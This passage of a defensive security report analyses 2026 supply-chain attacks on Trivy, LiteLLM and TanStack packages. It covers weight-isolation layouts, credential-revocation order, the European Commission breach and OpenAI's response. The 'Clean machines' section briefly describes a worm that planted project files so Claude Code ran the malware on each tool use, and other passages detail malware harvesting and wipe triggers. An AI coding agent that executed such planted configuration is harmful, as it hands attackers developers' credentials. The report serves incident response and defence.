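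This is only weak evidence that weights are safe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-funded state groups had never become public, and such groups often stay hidden for years. A company may also be unable to tell that its weights were stolen. If an attacker used a stolen key to download a model from cloud storage and the company didn't log downloads, there would be no record of the theft.

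Criminal groups, at least, seem to have less motive to steal model weights than credentials. TeamPCP wanted credentials it could sell or use for extortion, and a key is much easier to steal and sell than a 2-terabyte file. But the March data included cloud keys from hundreds of organisations, and some of those keys could have opened storage that held models. An AI company that lost such a key should check its storage logs for large downloads, even if no one has offered its model for sale.

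### A layout that keeps scanners away from weights

Suppose a company has a private model of 500 gigabytes, offers it to customers as an online service, and also uses LiteLLM to reach other companies' models. It could divide the work among six separate environments:

| Environment | What runs there | Access to weights | Credentials | Outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code scan | Trivy or a similar scanner | None | None | The scanner's vulnerability list |
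| File check | A scanner for models from outside | A copy of the outside model only | None | None |
| Conversion | The company's own pinned program | Read the original, write a new copy | Short-lived, for one model | Weight storage |
| Signing | The pinned signing program | None; it gets the list of hashes | The signing identity | The signing service |
| Serving | The model server | Read-only | Short-lived, for one model | Weight storage and the company's gateway |
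| Gateway | LiteLLM | None | Provider keys with spending limits | Approved AI providers and the model server |

For each release, the company builds the container image without the weights and sends it to the code scan. Meanwhile, the conversion job writes the model to a safetensors file and computes its hashes. The signing job signs the list of hashes, which is a few kilobytes, so it doesn't need to open the 500-gigabyte model. When the service starts, the server fetches the weights, checks the signature and loads them.

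If the March version of Trivy ran in the code scan, it could copy the company's source code but would find no weights or key to them. It would also have trouble sending the code anywhere, because the scan can connect only to the vulnerability list. If the malicious LiteLLM ran in the gateway, it could read the provider keys and customers' requests. The spending limits would keep the bill down, and the list of approved destinations would make it harder to send the stolen data out. The attackers could still query the company's own model, but they couldn't copy its files.

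A poisoned conversion program would do more harm, since it can read and change the weights. The company can keep this program small and use as few outside packages as possible. Before an important release, the company can also run a second converter on another machine and compare the output files. The server needs similar care because it holds the decrypted weights and connects to outside networks. A traffic limit and confidential computing help most there.

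The storage should accept connections only from the conversion and serving environments and log every download. The company could also leave a fake model where no employee or program has reason to open it, with an alarm that goes off when it is opened. RAND includes such decoys at Level 3, although many of its experts doubted that they work.

A small team that can't run six environments should start by moving third-party scanners off any machine that holds the weights or a key to them. This may require only a separate job and a container image without the model. The team could then give the gateway its own machine, because LiteLLM has had malicious releases twice.

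The company should then test the separation. For Level 4, RAND recommends placing a harmless program beside the weights and having it repeatedly try to copy itself and contact an outside address. A team can run a similar test in its code scan, using a short script that tries to open the weight storage, read other jobs' files and reach a website that isn't on the list. All three attempts should fail, and the team should run the script again whenever someone changes the pipeline.

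## Responding when a tool has been compromised

Separating tools from credentials limits what a hijacked tool can steal, but a team that has run one still has to work out what it took. The team then has to make the stolen credentials useless without letting the attacker collect their replacements. The response has eight steps:

| Step | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| 1. Establish whether the bad version ran | A job log shows the exact version or commit, and the time |
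| 2. Stop the affected jobs | No run is in progress, and schedules and triggers are off |
| 3. Preserve the logs | Copies exist in an account that the pipeline's credentials can't reach |
| 4. List every secret within reach | The list covers the tool's whole blast radius, using the workflow as it stood that day |
| 5. Revoke and replace the secrets | Each old credential fails when someone tries it |
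| 6. Look for new keys and accounts | Someone on the team can explain each one created since the bad run |
| 7. Rebuild from clean machines | Every image and package on the new machine is known to be safe |
| 8. Notify users | The notice gives versions, times and actions, and the team knows who received it |

### From the first warning to a list of secrets

Only a job's log shows which version of a tool it received, because the workflow file just lists the version requested. If the log doesn't record the version, the team has to compare the time of the run with the period when the bad version was available. For Trivy 0.69.4, CircleCI tells customers to check builds from 17:43 to 23:13 UTC on March 19, about two hours longer than the period Aqua Security gives. Using the longer period is safer, since a false alarm only creates some unnecessary work.

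A connection from the runner to the attackers' server, or an unexplained repository called `tpcp-docs` or `docs-tpcp` in the team's GitHub organisation, is strong evidence that the malware ran. Finding neither is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the malware created a repository only as a fallback. A team that can't rule out that the malware ran should assume it did.

A team may need to stop more than the jobs that run the tool known to be compromised. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* records that the foundation turned off all the "verified creator" actions it had previously allowed and warned its projects that builds might fail. This seems reasonable while nobody knows how far an attack has spread.

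A project that has itself published a bad release must also stop its distribution. In October 2026, LiteLLM learned of its malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, and PyPI froze it by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20. Jensen and Wang say this was because the company had to wake the people with access to the container registry. At least two people in different time zones should be able to withdraw a release from each registry.

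Hosted runners disappear after each job, so logs may be the only evidence left, and attackers can delete some of them. During the March attack, StepSecurity reconstructed events from GitHub's public activity feed and from details that people had shared before Aqua's discussion page disappeared. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) asks victims to keep pipeline logs, network logs, the names and versions of affected packages, and any extortion messages.

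The list of exposed secrets should include more than those on the pipeline's settings page. On companies' own runners, the Trivy malware also searched command histories, VPN settings and the files where Terraform, an infrastructure tool, records a cloud system's configuration. It could also request the machine's own temporary credentials from Amazon's cloud, and these don't appear in any list of stored secrets.

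### Why Aqua's first replacement failed

Aqua replaced its credentials after the February intrusion, but the attackers still had a way in on March 19. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so some still worked during the few days the replacement took.

An attacker with one working token could have used it to read each new secret as Aqua stored it, and so would no longer have needed that token by the time Aqua revoked it. Snyk quotes the Trivy team as saying that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens", but Aqua has not published a log showing that this happened.

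Aqua may also have missed a credential, which would have had the same result. Later events make this more plausible. SOCRadar records that Aqua revoked the compromised token at 22:42 UTC on March 19, but the attackers returned three days later. Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated. They still worked* adds that on March 22, a service account that nobody had thought was compromised touched 43 repositories in another organisation. Aqua therefore seems to have replaced credentials slowly and worked from an incomplete list of them.

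### A safe order for replacing credentials

Suppose an attacker has stolen a project's bot token, PyPI token and cloud key. The pipeline stores the PyPI token and the cloud key as secrets. The bot token can change workflows, so anyone who has it can run a job that reads both secrets.

| Time | Replacing them one at a time | Revoking all of them first |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The team revokes the old PyPI token and stores a new one | The team stops the pipeline and revokes all three credentials |
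| 09:20 | The attacker uses the bot token to read the new PyPI token | The attacker tries the bot token, which fails |
| 10:00 | The team revokes the old cloud key and stores a new one | The team tests the old credentials and removes any unknown keys, accounts and workflows |
| 10:20 | The attacker reads the new cloud key | There are no new secrets to read |
| 11:00 | The team replaces the bot token | The team creates three new credentials on a clean machine and restarts the pipeline |
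| Result | The attacker has two working credentials | The attacker has none |

The team has replaced everything by 11:00 in both cases, so a checklist that recorded only completed replacements would look the same for both. With the safe order, the team goes two hours without releases.

Some teams can't revoke every credential at once, for example because a service needs its cloud key to answer customers. They should first revoke the credentials that can read other secrets, such as owner accounts and tokens for secret stores, so that an attacker can't use them to read new secrets. They can then store a new cloud key where the remaining old credentials can't read it, switch the service over and revoke the old key.

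LiteLLM's response in October came close to the safe order. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. It then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attacker had taken. This was drastic, but the attacker had held an owner's token for 11 days. Asking staff to log in again would not have shut the attacker out, because the stolen GitHub tokens worked without a second login step.

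After revoking a credential, the team should try using it to check that it no longer works, since Cline's February incident began with a token the company thought it had deleted. An expired credential still needs investigation. CircleCI confirmed a case in which Trivy 0.69.4 stole a customer's temporary Amazon credential and someone used it to get into the customer's cloud account. Short-lived credentials give thieves less time, but they may still have enough time to create a permanent key.

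### The European Commission breach

An attacker did create a new key at the European Commission, which had been using the poisoned Trivy without knowing it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, published this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19 | The attacker steals an Amazon cloud key through Trivy, searches for more secrets and starts exploring the account |
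| March 24 | The Commission's security team receives alerts about misuse of Amazon's services, a possible account compromise and unusual traffic |
| March 25 | The Commission revokes the attacker's access and informs CERT-EU |
| March 27 | The Commission announces the breach |
| March 28 | The extortion group ShinyHunters publishes the stolen data |
| March 31 | The Commission begins meeting affected clients |

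The attacker took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed, from the hosting service behind the "europa.eu" websites. The data relates to up to 71 of its clients: 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It includes names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing email. Most of these files are automatic notifications, but some are bounced messages that may contain what members of the public wrote.

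The attacker could also have used the stolen key to manage other Commission cloud accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had moved into them. The websites stayed online and unchanged.

The first alerts came five days after the theft, although the attacker had done at least two unusual things much earlier. The attacker ran TruffleHog, a program that finds secrets and checks whether Amazon keys work by calling Amazon's Security Token Service, and added a new access key to an existing user. CERT-EU doesn't give an exact date for the new key, but says the attacker began exploring the account after adding it, and its timeline dates that exploration to March 19. An alert for either action could therefore have come on the first day.

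CERT-EU advises other organisations to check CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, for new keys and calls to the token service, but doesn't say whether the Commission had alerts for either. New keys are the better warning sign in most accounts because people rarely create them, while ordinary programs also call the token service.

The Commission might also have acted on Aqua's public warning of March 20. With a list of the jobs that ran Trivy, it could have searched their logs and revoked the key several days sooner. A traffic alert is less dependable. If the attacker had copied the 91.7 gigabytes steadily over five days, the speed would have been about 1.7 megabits a second, which is easy to miss on a busy hosting service.

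CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attacker got in through Trivy, for three reasons:

- The first break-in happened on the same day as the Trivy attack.
- The attacker went after Amazon credentials and cloud systems, as the Trivy malware did.
- The Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy at the time, which it had received through normal updates.

The third reason is the strongest. The second adds little, because many thieves want cloud keys. A network record of the key leaving the Commission's systems would have settled the question, but CERT-EU doesn't mention one. Still, the three reasons together make another route unlikely.

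### Malware that deletes files when a token is revoked

In May 2026, revoking a stolen token immediately could have done damage. The worm that spread through TanStack's packages installed a program called `gh-token-monitor` on developers' computers. According to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the program checked every 60 seconds, for 24 hours, whether the stolen token still worked on GitHub. If someone had revoked the token, the program deleted everything in the user's home folder.

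Akamai describes the same behaviour. Both companies sell security services, but some evidence comes from outside the industry's marketing. MEXC reports that a researcher posting as carlini found the script and warned people on GitHub to be careful when revoking tokens. Infinum published the part of the code containing the delete command, so other researchers can check it against the malware. The FBI's notice describes the worm but doesn't mention this feature.

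The evidence that the malware contained the trap is therefore good, but it is less clear how often the trap went off. Infinum found no infected machines of its own, so its account is based on reading the code.

Infinum first told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs themselves. It then used its device-management system to search every computer for a file the malware leaves behind. If it had found an infected machine, its plan was to disconnect the machine and copy the disk before replacing any credentials. BeyondMachines' *TanStack npm Packages Compromised in "Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Attack* gives a shorter procedure: stop the monitoring program, remove the malware's other startup files, and only then replace the credentials.

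Waiting to revoke the token also gives the attacker time to use it. The team should therefore disconnect the infected computer at once, copy its disk, and then immediately revoke the token from another computer. If the token can publish a widely used package and the infected computer has a recent backup, it is probably better to revoke the token without waiting for the disk copy, because the team can restore a home folder from the backup but can't recall a malicious package that users have already installed.

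The delay is rarely necessary for pipeline jobs. Infinum found that the malware shut itself down on most pipeline services, and a hosted runner's home folder contains nothing worth saving.

### OpenAI's two employee devices

The same worm infected two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (May 13, 2026) says the malware reached some internal code repositories that the two employees could open and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer data, changed its software or used the stolen credentials. An outside forensics firm helped with the investigation, but these findings come from OpenAI's own statement.

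OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended users' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted its code-deployment workflows. The repositories also contained OpenAI's app-signing certificates, which an attacker could use to try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine.

OpenAI replaced the certificates for all its platforms but didn't immediately revoke the old macOS one. Revoking it could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine apps signed with it. OpenAI gave Mac users until June 12 to update.

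During that month, OpenAI relied on notarization, Apple's check of Mac software before distribution. It arranged for Apple to stop notarizing new apps signed with the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed all past notarizations under the old certificate and found none that were unexpected. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

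OpenAI's case was a sensible exception to the rule of revoking first. An attacker can't use an old signing certificate to read the new one, whereas Aqua's attackers may have been able to use an old token to read its replacement. OpenAI also had another way to block most misuse. The remaining risk was to users who ignore macOS warnings.

OpenAI was already rolling out a delay on installing new packages and checks on their origin, but the two devices had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the malicious package. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI began these changes after a late-March attack through Axios, a JavaScript library, that also affected material used to sign its Mac apps. Staff whose computers can reach signing certificates should be among the first to get such protections.

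### Clean machines and honest notices

Removing a malicious package doesn't necessarily remove the malware. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) reports that the worm left files in project folders used by the coding assistant Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code. One of these files made Claude Code run the malware whenever the assistant used a tool. A developer who uninstalled the package and replaced every token could still lose the new tokens to the malware by opening the same project.

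The poisoned Trivy program also installed a backdoor on developers' computers. The backdoor waited five minutes and then began checking for further instructions. SOCRadar's records suggest that infected machines kept sending data after the attackers' packages were gone. The last record dates from 20:09 UTC on March 24, several hours after PyPI quarantined LiteLLM.

A team should build a new machine instead of trying to clean the old one. It should copy back only the files it needs and check project folders for unfamiliar startup settings. If the malware could reach a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers together, replacing the compromised machine isn't enough. SOCRadar reports that the LiteLLM malware tried to start a container with full control on every machine in the cluster.

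The team should also use the new machine to rebuild the releases made after the first bad run. It should compare each rebuild with the original release and withdraw the release if it can't explain the differences.

Users need a notice before the investigation is complete, because they have their own credentials to replace. The notice should list the affected versions, the exact times in UTC, the safe versions and the credentials at risk. It should also separate confirmed facts from guesses. LiteLLM posted regular updates during its October investigation, some of which turned out to be wrong, and then published a full account that replaced them. Publishing early is better than waiting for certainty, provided the team makes clear that the later account corrects the earlier ones. The team should also post the notice somewhere that an attacker with a stolen project account can't delete it.

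### The stolen data that surfaced in August

In August 2026, several security companies reported a large collection of secrets stolen in the March campaign. The companies count different things:

| Source | What it counted |
|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 "potentially exposed" pipelines |
| Hudson Rock | 433,909 files in a 153-gigabyte archive, with 118,829 captures from runners matched to 2,488 company domains |
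| SOCRadar | 2,188 records of organisations, 56 percent of them matched with high confidence |

InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, which gives Hudson Rock's figures, suggests that CloudSEK's count of 434,000 pipelines is actually a count of files. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of affected pipelines is probably much lower. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) warns that the figures don't show that malicious code ran in every pipeline.

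All three companies sell services that warn customers about stolen data, so they have a reason to emphasise its size. The working keys Kevin Beaumont found are the best independent evidence that the data is genuine. CERT-EU's investigation separately confirms that attackers used at least one key stolen through Trivy.

Reports of the Australian arrests provide a rough check on the scale. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations, and *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports more than 500,000 stolen credentials. These figures cover the group's attacks more broadly, so they don't confirm the contents of the August archive, but they make a total in the thousands of organisations plausible.

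The number of exposed secrets is a poor measure of the damage. SOCRadar's data lists 3,459 secrets from only six files for one organisation, and 2,242 pipeline runs but no secrets for Volkswagen. An earlier worm, in late 2025, exposed about 400,000 secrets, but IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that a scanner could confirm only about 10,000 as valid. However, more than 60 percent of the npm tokens from that leak still worked on December 1, so even a small share of usable secrets can be a serious problem.

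The companies also disagree about whether criminals were trading the March data. CPO Magazine reports that CloudSEK found no evidence of this on underground markets, but SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of it. They may have looked in different places or at different times. A victim should assume the data is for sale, since replacing a key is little trouble compared with having a stolen one used.

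Companies can search for their domain with a tool from Hudson Rock, but finding no match doesn't show that a company is safe, because many files contain working passwords and nothing that identifies their owner. Matches can also point to the wrong company. One file contained an email address from SiriusXM, but the server names showed that it came from AdsWizz, a subsidiary. A company's own pipeline logs from March are better evidence. If it no longer has them, it should replace any credential from that time that still works.
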